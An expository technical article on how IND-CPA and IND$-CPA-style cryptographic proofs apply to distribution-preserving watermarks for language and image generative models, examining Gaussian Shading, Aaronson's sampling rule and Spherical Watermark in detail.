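# What IND-CPA-style proofs establish about distribution-preserving watermarks for generative models

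## What a keyed sampler does and how cryptographers define security

A provenance watermark is a hidden signal in machine-generated text, images or sound that lets the holder of a secret key test whether a given model produced the content. Providers want such a test so they can flag synthetic news images, check student essays, or keep a model's own output out of the next model's training data. Early watermarks for language models changed the output to create the signal. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a sampler that favours one half of the vocabulary and a detector that looks for a surplus from that half. But a bias large enough for the detector to find is also large enough for a user to measure, and it may reduce the quality of the output.

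Another family of watermarks leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only where its random numbers come from. A generative model uses random numbers to make each choice, and a keyed sampler computes those numbers from a secret key. To anyone without the key, the numbers look random, so the marked output looks like ordinary output. Cryptographers can prove this using definitions they first wrote for encryption, and what the proof establishes depends on the exact wording of those definitions.

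### A model as a function of random numbers

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler then draws one. Only the draw is random, so one can generate all the randomness outside the model and supply it as an input. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) accordingly treats text generation as a deterministic map from a prompt and a list of random numbers to a text. The same prompt and numbers always give the same text, while fresh random numbers give a text with the model's usual distribution.

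Suppose the model assigns probability 0.7 to "yes" as the next token and 0.3 to "no". An ordinary sampler draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and outputs "yes" if u is below 0.7, which happens with probability 0.7. The keyed sampler applies the same threshold, but it computes u from the secret key and the token's position. For larger vocabularies, Christ and colleagues write each token as a string of bits and choose the bits one at a time. GPT-4's 100,277 tokens need about 17 bits each.

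The detector holds the key, so it can recompute every u without the prompt or the model's probabilities. In marked text, "yes" tends to go with low values of u and "no" with high ones. Christ and colleagues therefore score each "yes" as ln(1/u) and each "no" as ln(1/(1−u)). Text written independently of the key scores 1 per position on average. Marked text scores higher, and the expected excess equals the entropy of the choice, a measure of how unpredictable it was. For a 0.7/0.3 split, the excess is about 0.61. After a hundred such choices, the expected excess is 61, while the score of unmarked text has a standard deviation of 10. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 1, every u leads to the same token, so the excess is zero and no sampler of this kind can mark the answer.

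Diffusion models, which make images, fit the same description. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, write the model as a function Generate(prompt, z), where the latent z is an array of n numbers that the ordinary sampler draws independently from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). A neural network removes noise from z over a fixed number of steps, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Their keyed sampler draws fresh magnitudes for the n numbers but takes the signs from a keyed string of bits. A standard Gaussian number is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its magnitude, so if the bits were truly random, the latent would have exactly the same distribution as in the ordinary sampler.

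To detect the mark, the key holder runs the diffusion model backwards (inversion) to estimate the latent, then reads the signs of that estimate. The estimate is inexact even for someone who knows the prompt, so some signs are wrong and the scheme needs redundancy. Gaussian Shading repeats its message many times before encrypting it, while pseudorandom codes build error correction into the random-looking string.

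### Three algorithms and four goals

Christ and colleagues define a watermarking scheme as three algorithms. Setup takes a security parameter λ, in effect the key length, and outputs a secret key. Wat takes the key and a prompt and returns a marked response. Detect takes the key and a piece of content and returns true or false. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), extends this definition to any generative model and allows different keys for generating content, detecting the watermark, reading an embedded message and attributing content to a provider.

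A designer can require four properties of these algorithms. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) compares most of them by what the attacker is given, and the comparison shows that they overlap little. The table gives the version of each in which the detection key stays secret.

| Goal | What the attacker has | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
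| Undetectability | The original model, plus answers to chosen prompts from a source that is either the original or the marked model | The attacker can tell which source it is |
| Soundness | Nothing that depends on the key | The detector flags the attacker's content |
| Robustness | Marked outputs and the detector's verdicts | A copy altered within the stated limits passes as unmarked |
| Unforgeability | Marked outputs and the detector's verdicts | The detector accepts content that is far from every marked output the attacker received |

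Undetectability is a demanding goal because the attacker may have a complete copy of the model and may choose each prompt based on earlier answers. Only the key is secret. Undetectability also rules out any loss of quality that an efficient test could detect, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out in their survey, such a test would itself tell the marked and unmarked models apart. The guarantee is computational, meaning that it covers only attackers with limited computing time. Zhao and colleagues also note that no watermark can be undetectable to an attacker without such a limit.

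Distortion-freeness is weaker than undetectability. It requires only that a single response have exactly the original distribution when averaged over a random key. In an extreme case described by Gunn and colleagues, a provider fixes the sampler's random numbers permanently, so that each prompt has one possible answer. Any single response would still have the right distribution, but anyone who repeated a prompt would notice that the answer never changed. "Distribution-preserving" can therefore mean preserving the distribution exactly or computationally, and for one output or for many, and the proofs differ accordingly. Undetectability requires computational preservation across many outputs. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) extends that definition by requiring the mark to stay hidden even from someone who holds a detection key for other kinds of output.

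Soundness protects people who write their own text from being falsely flagged. Christ and colleagues fix an arbitrary text before drawing the key, and require that the detector flag that text with only negligible probability. This definition makes no assumption about how people write, but it does require the text to be independent of the key. Lin and colleagues observe that a user who honestly but heavily rewrites a watermarked answer falls outside the guarantee, because the result may still correlate with the key.

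Robustness must be defined against specific changes. A user can always replace a marked image with an unrelated one, and a detector that still returned "true" would be flagging everything. Zhao and colleagues therefore define robustness relative to a stated channel, meaning a process that alters the content, and only for responses with enough randomness to carry a mark.

Under the strictest form of unforgeability, no one without the key can produce accepted content that the model did not output word for word. This conflicts with robustness, because someone can change a few words of a marked answer to make it offensive, and a robust detector will still accept it, as it should. Zhao and colleagues resolve the conflict with a separate attribution algorithm that accepts only exact copies. Lin and colleagues instead count a text as a forgery only if it is far from every marked output the attacker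 saw. Forgery remains a problem for schemes already proved undetectable. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from two such image watermarks and has to add a mechanism that exposes forgery attempts.

### Adversaries and their advantage

In cryptography, an adversary is any algorithm that tries to break a stated security goal. It can use any strategy, and the only limit is that it must be efficient, meaning that its running time stays below some polynomial in the key length.

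Cryptographers measure an adversary's success by its advantage, which is how much more often it answers "marked" on marked outputs than on unmarked ones. An adversary that answers "marked" for 53 per cent of marked batches and 50 per cent of unmarked ones has an advantage of 0.03. One that always answers "marked" has an advantage of 0. A scheme meets the definition if every efficient adversary's advantage is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the key length. For key length n, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not.

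"Negligible" describes a trend as keys grow longer, but a provider has to pick one key length, so cryptographers work out explicit bounds for practical sizes. Rogaway's *Nonce-Based Symmetric Encryption* proves that an adversary who sees σ n-bit blocks from a certain cipher mode has an advantage of at most σ²/2ⁿ. For 2⁴⁰ blocks of 128 bits each, about 18 terabytes, the bound is 2⁻⁴⁸. It treats the underlying block cipher as a perfectly random permutation, so any advantage the adversary gains from a weakness in the real cipher must be added.

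### Long random-looking strings from a short key

A keyed sampler needs a great many random-looking numbers and has only a short key. Cryptography supplies a few standard tools for this.

A pseudorandom generator (PRG) stretches a short secret seed into a long string that no efficient adversary can tell from a random one. A pseudorandom function (PRF) is more flexible, because one can compute its value at any point. The textbook chapter *Security Against Chosen Plaintext Attacks* (Rosulek, 2021) explains PRFs with a huge table of random entries that two people share. One announces "entry 674696273" and masks a message with that entry. An eavesdropper hears the number but learns nothing about the entry. A PRF lets both people compute the table from a short key. In the formal test, the adversary queries a black box that contains either the keyed function or a truly random one, and must say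 which.

A stream cipher uses such a tool to encrypt messages. It computes a keystream from a key and a second input, called the nonce, then XORs the keystream with the message, which flips each message bit wherever the keystream has a 1. The receiver computes the same keystream and flips those bits back. According to *Towards a Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Thietke, Müller and colleagues, 2025), Gaussian Shading uses the stream cipher ChaCha20, which takes a 256-bit key and a 96-bit nonce.

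The nonce is a value that the sender uses only once, so that a fixed key gives fresh-looking randomness every time. It need not be random or secret, but it must never repeat under the same key. For the text sampler, this means u = F(key; nonce, j) for the j-th token, with a new nonce for each response. Ordinary encryption software sends the nonce along with the ciphertext, but a watermarked response has no separate field for it. Christ and colleagues remark that a provider who could write the nonce openly into the text could just as well append the word "WATERMARK!". Much of the difference between schemes is in how the detector recovers the nonce.

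### The two games

Cryptographers define secure encryption by a game between an adversary and a challenger, the party that holds the key. IND-CPA stands for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. In Rosulek's version the moves are these:

1. The challenger draws a secret key and tosses a coin for "left" or "right". It keeps both to itself.
2. The adversary submits two messages of equal length.
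3. The challenger encrypts the left or the right message, as the coin decided, and returns the ciphertext.
4. The adversary repeats moves 2 and 3 as often as its running time allows, with the same coin and key throughout. It may base new messages on earlier ciphertexts.
5. The adversary guesses the coin.

If the adversary puts the same message on both sides, it gets an encryption of a text it chose, hence the term "chosen plaintext". The scheme is secure if no efficient adversary guesses noticeably better than chance.

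Any scheme that always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext is insecure, because the adversary can recognise a repeated message and achieve an advantage of 1. Something must therefore change between encryptions. In Rogaway's nonce-based version of the game, the adversary can choose any nonces as long as it never repeats one. Such an adversary is called nonce-respecting, and a security proof for this game covers only nonce-respecting adversaries.

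IND$-CPA replaces the comparison between two messages by a comparison with pure noise. The dollar sign is the cryptographer's symbol for random bits.

1. The challenger draws a secret key and tosses a coin for "real" or "random".
2. The adversary submits one message and a nonce that it has not used before.
3. If the coin shows "real", the challenger returns the encryption. If it shows "random", the challenger ignores the message and returns uniformly random bits of the same length as the ciphertext.
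4. The adversary repeats moves 2 and 3 as it likes.
5. The adversary guesses the coin.

A scheme that passes this test also passes the IND-CPA test, because if encryptions of the left and right messages both look like random strings, nobody can tell them apart. The converse is false. In an exercise by Rosulek, a designer puts two zeros in front of every ciphertext of a good scheme. The zeros reveal nothing about the message, so the scheme remains IND-CPA secure. But random strings begin with two zeros only a quarter of the time, so an adversary who checks for them has an advantage of 3/4.

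The difference hardly matters for encryption, and Rogaway concedes that random-looking ciphertexts go beyond what people intuitively ask of a cipher. But a keyed sampler uses the ciphertext as its source of randomness, so the difference matters a great deal for watermarks. With the two zeros in front of the ciphertext, the first two numbers in every image's latent would have fixed signs, and anyone who inverted a few images could see it. A proof that assumes only plain IND-CPA security would therefore not establish undetectability.

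Thietke and colleagues restate the IND$-CPA game with images in place of ciphertexts. The adversary first collects marked images for messages and nonces of its choice. It then submits one more message and nonce, receives either a marked image or one generated from a truly random latent, and guesses which it received. They call the scheme secure if the adversary guesses correctly with probability at most one half plus a negligible amount.

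### How a reduction works

The proofs connect the watermark to the cipher by a reduction, a method for turning any successful attacker on the watermark into a successful attacker on the cipher. For example, if a program D can tell the text sampler's output from the original model's, one can use D to build a program A that breaks the PRF.

A is given the black box from the PRF test. It runs D and acts as the provider. Whenever D sends a prompt, A runs the language model itself, queries the box for each u, applies the threshold and returns the finished text. If the box contains the PRF, D receives marked text. If the box contains a truly random function, every query at a new point returns a fresh uniform number, so D receives ordinary text. A then outputs D's answer as its own. A's advantage against the PRF therefore equals D's advantage against the watermark, so if no efficient program has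 more than a negligible advantage against the PRF, D's advantage against the watermark is also negligible.

The argument depends on three conditions. A has to run the model, so the model must be efficient. No query to the box may repeat, as the nonce rule requires. The cipher must also be secure, which is an assumption that Thietke and colleagues make for ChaCha20 on the grounds that nobody knows an attack better than the generic ones. The reduction needs no facts about language, images or the quality of the model, so the same argument can cover every prompt and every model.

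### The origin in steganography

The approach is older than generative AI. Steganography means hiding the existence of a message, and in 1983 Gustavus Simmons posed its standard problem, in which two prisoners plan an escape through letters that a warden reads. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) brought the problem into modern cryptography by defining secrecy through computational indistinguishability. The warden in this paper plays a game much like the ones above. It may sample ordinary messages from the channel as often as it likes. It then queries a second source, which returns either messages with hidden content or ordinary ones, and outputs one bit.

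One of the constructions in that paper is a direct precursor of the keyed sampler. The sender encrypts the hidden message with an IND$-CPA-secure cipher and gets a string of random-looking bits. To transmit a bit, the sender draws ordinary messages from the channel until one maps to that bit under a public function that outputs 0 and 1 equally often. If the bits were truly random, the messages would follow their usual distribution, so Hopper and colleagues can turn any warden who detects the hidden message into an attacker on the cipher with the same advantage. In the later journal version, they prove that secure steganography requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. One-way functions are also enough to build a PRF, so the method relies on the weakest possible assumption.

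The 2002 constructions could not be applied directly to watermarking because they require some unpredictability in every block that the channel produces, and a user can ask a chatbot a question with only one possible answer. Christ and colleagues get around this with a sampler that has access to the model's probabilities at every step. It uses them to measure how much randomness has gone into the text and starts marking only when there is enough.

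The 2002 paper also separated secrecy from other goals. Hopper and colleagues define robustness by a second game, in which the warden alters messages within set limits, and they treat a warden who fabricates valid messages as another case. Encryption theory makes similar distinctions. Rogaway describes one game in which the adversary may also have ciphertexts decrypted and a separate one for fabricated ciphertexts, and *On Steganographic Chosen Covertext Security* calls the notion behind the original warden's game "standard and weaker". In the IND-CPA and IND$-CPA games, the adversary can only choose inputs and read the outputs. It cannot alter an output and learn whether the mark is still there, see the key, or query the detector.

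## The proof for image models: random-looking bits give an unchanged image distribution

Gaussian Shading, a watermark for diffusion models, has a short security proof. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built it for Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model, and described it as "performance-lossless", meaning that no efficient test can tell a marked image from an ordinary one. The proof first shows that random signs leave the distribution of a Gaussian latent unchanged, then reduces the security of the images to the security of the cipher.

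### How Gaussian Shading chooses a latent

The latent for a 512 × 512 pixel image has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 coordinates. The provider gives each user a random 256-bit identifier and repeats it 64 times to get one bit per coordinate. It then XORs these bits with a ChaCha20 keystream. Each ciphertext bit sets the sign of one coordinate, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and the provider samples the magnitude using fresh randomness.

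In practice the sampler does both at once. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below z. For a ciphertext bit c, the sampler draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets

z = Φ⁻¹((c + u)/2).

If c is 0, the fraction lies between 0 and ½ and z is negative. If c is 1, it lies between ½ and 1 and z is positive. The detector can therefore recover c from the sign of z alone.

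Here is a toy version with four coordinates and an identifier consisting of the single bit 1:

| | Coord. 1 | Coord. 2 | Coord. 3 | Coord. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the identifier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keystream | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ciphertext c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fresh random u | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| (c + u)/2 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Latent z | 0.39 | −0.20 | −0.64 | 0.13 |
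| Estimate of z after inversion | 0.45 | −0.31 | −0.58 | −0.04 |
| Bit read from the sign | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After XOR with the keystream | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The fourth coordinate was close to zero, so a small error in the inversion changed its sign. The other three copies still give 1, so the detector's majority vote is 1. With 64 copies of each bit, the vote tolerates many more errors. With XOR, one wrong sign flips only one copy of one bit, while some other encryption methods would turn a single wrong bit into a whole block of wrong bits.

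The table also shows why the scheme needs encryption. Without the keystream, all four coordinates would be positive. In a full-size latent, the same 256 signs would appear 64 times in every image the user made.

Yang and colleagues also describe a version that stores l > 1 bits per coordinate. The sampler cuts the Gaussian into 2ˡ slices of equal probability, and the ciphertext determines the slice. They chose one bit per coordinate and 64 copies of the identifier as the best balance between its length and its resistance to damage.

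### Random signs leave the Gaussian unchanged

Let φ(z) be the density of the standard Gaussian. When a coordinate must be positive, the sampler draws it from the right half of the bell curve. That half contains only half of the total probability, so the density is doubled to 2φ(z) for positive z and is 0 for negative z. When a coordinate must be negative, the density is 2φ(z) for negative z and 0 for positive z.

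Now suppose that the ciphertext bit is truly random. At any positive z, the overall density is

½ · 2φ(z) + ½ · 0 = φ(z),

and the same holds at any negative z. The coordinate therefore has exactly the standard Gaussian distribution, with no approximation. The version with 2ˡ slices works in the same way, because each slice has density 2ˡφ(z) and the ciphertext chooses it with probability 1/2ˡ.

For the whole latent, the bits must also be independent of one another. If a scheme always gave the first two coordinates the same random sign, each coordinate would be Gaussian on its own, but their product would never be negative, and anyone who looked at both would notice. If all 16,384 bits are random and independent, the coordinates are independent too, and the latent has exactly the distribution that the ordinary sampler produces.

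A real keystream cannot meet this condition exactly. ChaCha20's key and nonce total only 352 bits, so for a given identifier at most 2³⁵² of the 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible sign patterns can occur. Someone with unlimited computing time could list them all and check whether an image's pattern was on the list. Yang and colleagues write that the ciphertext follows a uniform distribution, which is not exactly true, but their security proof correctly treats it as pseudorandom. The latent is exactly Gaussian if the bits are random, but only computationally indistinguishable from Gaussian if they come from ChaCha20.

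### From the cipher to the image

The remaining step is a reduction like the one for text. Suppose a tester A answers "marked" more often for marked images than for ordinary ones, by some margin δ. We can then use A to build a program B that recognises the output of ChaCha20.

B receives 16,384 bits and has to decide whether they came from the cipher or from a truly random source. It draws magnitudes, attaches the signs that the bits dictate, runs the diffusion model on a prompt, shows the finished image to A and repeats A's answer. If the bits came from the cipher, A was looking at a marked image. If they were random, the latent was exactly Gaussian, so A was looking at an ordinary image. Hence

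|Pr[A(marked) = 1] − Pr[A(ordinary) = 1]| = |Pr[B(ciphertext) = 1] − Pr[B(random bits) = 1]|,

where an output of 1 means "marked" for A and "cipher" for B. The left side is δ, so B has advantage δ against ChaCha20. It runs only slightly longer than A, by the time it takes to generate one image. If nobody can tell ChaCha20's output from random bits in reasonable time, δ must be negligible.

The argument works because the adversary could run the diffusion model without help. If no efficient program can distinguish two sources of bits, none can distinguish the images that an efficient program makes from them. The argument also covers any efficient processing of the image afterwards, so A may invert the image to estimate the latent or train a classifier on thousands of its own images.

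Yang and colleagues assume that the provider keeps the model private. They need this assumption to prevent forgery, but not to prove undetectability, because B runs the model itself. The choice of sampler also matters little to the proof. Their detector relies on inversion, so they can only use samplers that follow a deterministic path from latent to image. With a sampler that added new noise at every step, the images would still be indistinguishable from ordinary ones, but the detector might no longer find the mark.

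### From one image to many

Yang and colleagues' inequality compares one marked image with one ordinary image, but each of a provider's customers makes many images. With a fixed key and nonce, all of one user's images would carry the same pattern of signs, which would be detectable from two images but not from one.

Lee and Chang (2026) call the two situations IND0 and IND1 in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*. In IND0, the adversary sees a single latent and guesses whether it is marked. In IND1, it first receives a large collection of latents labelled as marked or unmarked, then classifies a new one. They list Gaussian Shading as meeting only IND0. According to its introduction, *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) is an attempt by the Gaussian Shading group to keep the many-image property with a fixed key.

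Thietke and colleagues extend the proof to many images by requiring a new nonce for each one. In their IND$-CPA game, the adversary collects q marked images before it has to classify one more image. They point out that Yang and colleagues had proved only the case q = 0. Their conclusion is correct, but the calculation leading to it contains a mistake.

The game's coin is fair, so the adversary A wins with probability

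Pr[win] = ½ · Pr[A(marked) = 1] + ½ · Pr[A(ordinary) = 0].

Thietke and colleagues then evaluate the two terms separately. They argue that an ordinary image gives the adversary no information, so the adversary guesses correctly with probability ½. For a marked image, they put the probability at ½ plus a negligible amount that grows with the number of images seen. The total is ½ plus a negligible amount.

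But an adversary that always answers "marked" is right about every marked image and wrong about every ordinary one, so its probabilities of answering correctly are 1 and 0. Only their average is ½. No assumption about ChaCha20 can rule this adversary out, since it never looks at the image. A lack of information limits how much the adversary's answers can depend on whether the image is marked, but it does not determine how often the adversary gives each answer.

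The repair is to bound a difference. Since Pr[A(ordinary) = 0] equals 1 − Pr[A(ordinary) = 1], the formula becomes

Pr[win] = ½ + ½ · (Pr[A(marked) = 1] − Pr[A(ordinary) = 1]).

The difference in brackets is the adversary's advantage. An adversary that always answers "marked" has an advantage of 0, and one with an advantage of 0.03 wins with probability 0.515. Yang and colleagues had used a difference of this kind for their single image, and Rogaway defines IND$ security in the same way.

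We must still show that the bracket is small when the adversary has already seen q marked images. Rogaway's game for the cipher differs slightly in that the answers are either all real ciphertexts or all random bits. Let ε be the largest advantage of any efficient, nonce-respecting adversary in that game with q + 1 queries, and suppose that A receives only ordinary images.

- If A receives q marked images and then another marked one, its rate of "marked" answers can differ from the all-ordinary case by at most ε. Otherwise a program that passed every request on to the cipher game, and turned the replies into images, would beat ε.
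- If A receives q marked images and then an ordinary one, the same bound holds. This time the program passes on only the first q requests and makes the last image from its own random bits.

Each version of Thietke and colleagues' game is therefore within ε of the all-ordinary case, so the two versions are within 2ε of each other. This means the adversary wins with probability at most ½ + ε.

For ChaCha20, the value of ε is assumed, not proved. Its keys are always 256 bits, so the statement that ε shrinks as keys grow longer does not strictly apply. Thietke and colleagues concede that no real cipher strictly meets the definition. They estimate that the best known attacks take about 2ⁿᐟ² steps for an n-bit key, or 2¹²⁸ steps here.

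### Why plain IND-CPA is too weak

The reduction must compare a ciphertext with random bits, because only truly random bits produce an ordinary image. IND-CPA security does not guarantee that ciphertexts are indistinguishable from random bits, as Rosulek's example of the extra zeros showed.

Adding a single 0 to the front of every ciphertext leaves a cipher IND-CPA secure, but it would make Gaussian Shading's watermark detectable. The first coordinate of the latent would be negative in every marked image but in only half of ordinary ones. The chance that 20 ordinary images all have a negative first coordinate is 1/2²⁰, about one in a million, so 20 images are enough to recognise the watermark with almost complete certainty.

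The attack still works when inversion introduces errors. Suppose the adversary misestimates the sign one time in ten and answers "marked" if at least 15 of the 20 estimates are negative. It then answers "marked" for 98.9 per cent of marked batches and 2.1 per cent of ordinary ones, an advantage of about 0.97.

A designer could make this mistake without adding useless zeros. Gaussian Shading copies the identifier and then encrypts the copies. If a provider instead encrypted the 256 bits first and then copied the ciphertext 64 times, the result would still be IND-CPA secure, because anyone can copy a ciphertext. But groups of 64 coordinates would always share a sign, and a single image would reveal this pattern. Thietke and colleagues explain that the provider cannot simply attach the nonce to the ciphertext for the same reason. The nonce would need repeated bits to survive inversion errors,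 and the repetition would be visible.

Rogaway observes that ordinary encryption schemes that achieve IND-CPA usually also achieve IND$-CPA. The cipher is therefore less of a concern for a watermark designer than what the software adds to its output, such as a fixed header or a repetition code.

### Quality and privacy

Two useful guarantees follow from the proof with little extra work. The first is about image quality. Let Q be any score between 0 and 1 that a computer can calculate efficiently from an image, for example an estimate of how well the picture matches its prompt. Consider an adversary that calculates Q and then answers "marked" with probability Q. Its advantage is

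E[Q(marked)] − E[Q(ordinary)],

the difference between the average scores. The proof limits this advantage to ε, so the average score cannot change by more than ε in either direction. For a score between 0 and 100 the limit is 100ε. If ε were 2⁻⁴⁰, the average could move by less than one ten-billionth of a point.

The argument does not depend on what Q measures, so it also covers future metrics and human judges. If a panel of people could reliably see that marked images were worse, one could tell ChaCha20's output from random bits by turning the bits into images and asking the panel.

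Many common metrics are calculated from a whole batch of images. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), for instance, compares the statistics of generated images with those of a reference set (lower is better). The proof covers such metrics only in its many-image version, which requires a new nonce for every image.

The measurements agree with the theory. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Yang and colleagues report an average FID of 25.20 with the watermark and 25.23 without it, which is well within the variation between batches. Thietke and colleagues used a different set-up and obtained 66.65 with fresh nonces and 66.75 without a watermark, with standard deviations of about 0.7. These experiments could not have detected a very small change, and the proof does not depend on them. They are more useful for checking the software, since a programming error can change the images even when the proof is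 correct.

Yang and colleagues' comparison also shows why an unchanged distribution is a stricter requirement than good quality. Images marked with RivaGAN, which uses a neural network to watermark finished images, had an FID of 24.24. This was better than the unmarked images' score, but the difference was statistically significant, so the watermark had altered the distribution.

The other guarantee is privacy, meaning that nobody without the key can efficiently learn anything about the identifier inside an image. Rosulek proves the corresponding fact for ciphers by a chain of substitutions. The first step replaces the encryption of the left-hand message with random bits, which no efficient adversary notices. Random bits do not depend on the message, so swapping the left-hand message for the right-hand one changes nothing. The last step replaces the random bits with the encryption of the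 right-hand message.

By the same chain of steps, an outsider cannot distinguish images carrying Alice's identifier from unmarked images, or unmarked images from those carrying Bob's. An outsider who collects pictures from the web therefore cannot use the watermark to find out which of them came from the same account. This holds even if the outsider knows both identifiers, because the adversary chooses them in the IND$-CPA game. The provider has the key and can still read the identifiers. The guarantee covers only the watermark, so other clues, such as a picture's subject or file name, may still reveal who made it.

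Privacy, unlike quality, needs only IND-CPA security. With the extra 0 in front of every ciphertext, anyone can see that Alice's and Bob's images are marked, but nobody can tell which are Alice's.

### A watermark without a cipher

Storing a nonce for every image burdens the provider, and some designers have tried to do without encryption. In *Spherical Watermark*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) present an "encryption-free" scheme that uses the same secret settings for all images. They define losslessness as Yang and colleagues do, requiring that no efficient adversary can tell a marked latent from a Gaussian one, but they prove a different and much weaker property.

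In its default setting, the scheme repeats a 512-bit identifier 31 times and appends 512 fresh random bits, called padding, to make 16,384 bits. It XORs each copy of an identifier bit with one padding bit, using a secret table that pairs the 31 copies of each identifier bit with 31 different padding bits. The padding stays in the sequence unchanged.

The sampler then turns each of the n = 16,384 bits into a coordinate of +1/√n or −1/√n, which gives a point on the unit sphere in n dimensions. It rotates this point by a fixed secret matrix and multiplies it by a random length, drawn from the distribution of a Gaussian vector's length. A Gaussian vector is a uniformly random direction multiplied by an independent random length from the same distribution, so the latent would be exactly Gaussian if the direction were uniform on the sphere.

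The direction is not uniform, because only finitely many points can occur. Hu and colleagues prove that any three of the 16,384 bits are independent if the identifier and padding bits are all random. The points therefore form a spherical 3-design, meaning that every polynomial of degree three or less in the coordinates has the same average over these points as over the whole sphere. So the marked latents have the right means, variances, pairwise correlations and third-order moments.

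An efficient adversary may still be able to recognise them. For example, if three bits are random and a fourth is their XOR, any three of the four bits are independent, but the XOR of all four is always 0, which anyone can check.

Spherical Watermark contains relations of this kind. Let m be an identifier bit and a and b the padding bits that mask two of its copies. The sequence contains m⊕a, m⊕b, a and b, and their XOR is always 0. Another discrepancy would remain even with better bits. Before the rotation, the fourth power of every coordinate is 1/n², but the average fourth power over the sphere is 3/(n(n + 2)), almost three times as large. Someone who knew the secret matrix could undo the rotation of a single exact latent and see that all 16,384 coordinates had the same magnitude.

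Security thus depends on whether an adversary without the matrix can detect these patterns after the rotation. Hu and colleagues do not reduce that question to any problem cryptographers believe is hard. With Gaussian Shading and fresh nonces, a successful statistical test would be an attack on ChaCha20. But a test that used moments above the third could succeed against Spherical Watermark without contradicting any of its theorems.

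The theorem also assumes a random identifier, but a user's identifier may well stay the same from one image to the next. In that case the XOR of m⊕a and a is always m, so even pairs of bits are no longer independent. With the default settings, all of one user's latents then lie in a fixed 512-dimensional subspace, and a rotation does not change its dimension. Any 513 of these latents are linearly dependent, whereas 513 ordinary latents almost never are. An adversary who has only images must estimate the latents inexactly, which makes this dependence harder to detect, but the theorem does not show that detection would fail.

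Hu and colleagues support the scheme mainly with experiments. They trained one neural network to detect marked latents and another to detect marked images, and both performed at chance, with about 50 per cent accuracy. But the latent classifier always detected Tree-Ring, an older watermark that draws rings in the latent's frequency spectrum. The image test used ten images from each of 100 users, far fewer per user than the 513 at which exact latents must become dependent.

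The abstract of *Spherical Watermark* accurately states the theorem that the watermark preserves the distribution "up to third-order moments", and Hu and colleagues list as a limitation that higher moments may deviate. But their conclusion calls the latents "provably and empirically indistinguishable" from Gaussian ones. The proof supports that description only for tests that apply polynomials of degree three or less to a single latent with a random identifier.

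## The proof for text models: one response versus many

As with images, the proof for a single text response is short. A few lines of calculus show that a keyed sampler can give the response exactly the model's distribution. Every further response under the same key needs a new nonce, and the detector has to recover that nonce from the text alone.

### Aaronson's rule

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a keyed sampler that chooses among all tokens at once, so that nobody has to write tokens as bits first. For each token i in the vocabulary, the sampler computes a number uᵢ between 0 and 1 from the key and the last few tokens of the text. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, the sampler outputs the token with the largest value of

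uᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

Unlikely tokens have large exponents, and a large exponent shrinks any number between 0 and 1, so the sampler picks an unlikely token only if its u is close to 1. Suppose the model gives "yes" probability 0.7 and "no" probability 0.3, and the key yields u = 0.60 for "yes" and u = 0.90 for "no". Then "yes" gets 0.60^(1/0.7) = 0.48 and "no" gets 0.90^(1/0.3) = 0.70, so the sampler outputs "no".

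Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *CertMark*, give a short proof that each token wins with its original probability. Assume that the u's are independent and uniform. The value uᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is at most s exactly when uᵢ is at most s^pᵢ, which happens with probability s^pᵢ. The density of that value at s is therefore pᵢ·s^(pᵢ−1). Token i wins with the value s if every other token's value lies below s, and the probability of this is the product of s^pⱼ over all the other tokens j. Hence

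Pr[token i wins] = ∫₀¹ pᵢ · s^(pᵢ−1) · ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ s^pⱼ ds = pᵢ · ∫₀¹ s^(p₁+p₂+…−1) ds = pᵢ.

The last step works because the probabilities add up to 1, which makes the exponent 0. Many papers use an equivalent form called Gumbel-max sampling, which picks the token with the largest ln pᵢ − ln(−ln uᵢ). Taking the logarithm of Aaronson's expression twice, and flipping the sign each time, gives this formula and leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged.

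The winning token tends to have a high u, so the detector recomputes u for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1−u). In text written independently of the key, each term averages 1, so n tokens score n on average, with a standard deviation of √n. In marked text, a token to which the model gave probability 1/k scores 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k on average. That is 1 for a token with probability 1, 1.5 for one with probability 1/2 and about 7.5 for one with probability 1/1000.

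For the single choice between "yes" and "no", Aaronson's rule gives an average excess of 0.45, less than the 0.61 of the threshold sampler, which compares one u with the probability of "yes". Aaronson's rule does better with large vocabularies because the threshold sampler splits each token into about 17 bits, each of which adds noise to the score, while Aaronson's detector adds only one noisy term per token.

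### Three meanings of "distribution-preserving"

The proof assumed independent, uniform u's. A real sampler computes them from one short key and may compute the same ones twice, so researchers use "distribution-preserving" for three different claims:

- A sampler is distortion-free if a single response has exactly the model's distribution, averaged over random keys. The claim holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing time, but only if the u's are truly random.
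- A sampler is computationally distortion-free if no efficient adversary can tell a single marked response from an ordinary one.
- A sampler is undetectable if the same holds for many responses under one key, to prompts that the adversary chooses as it goes.

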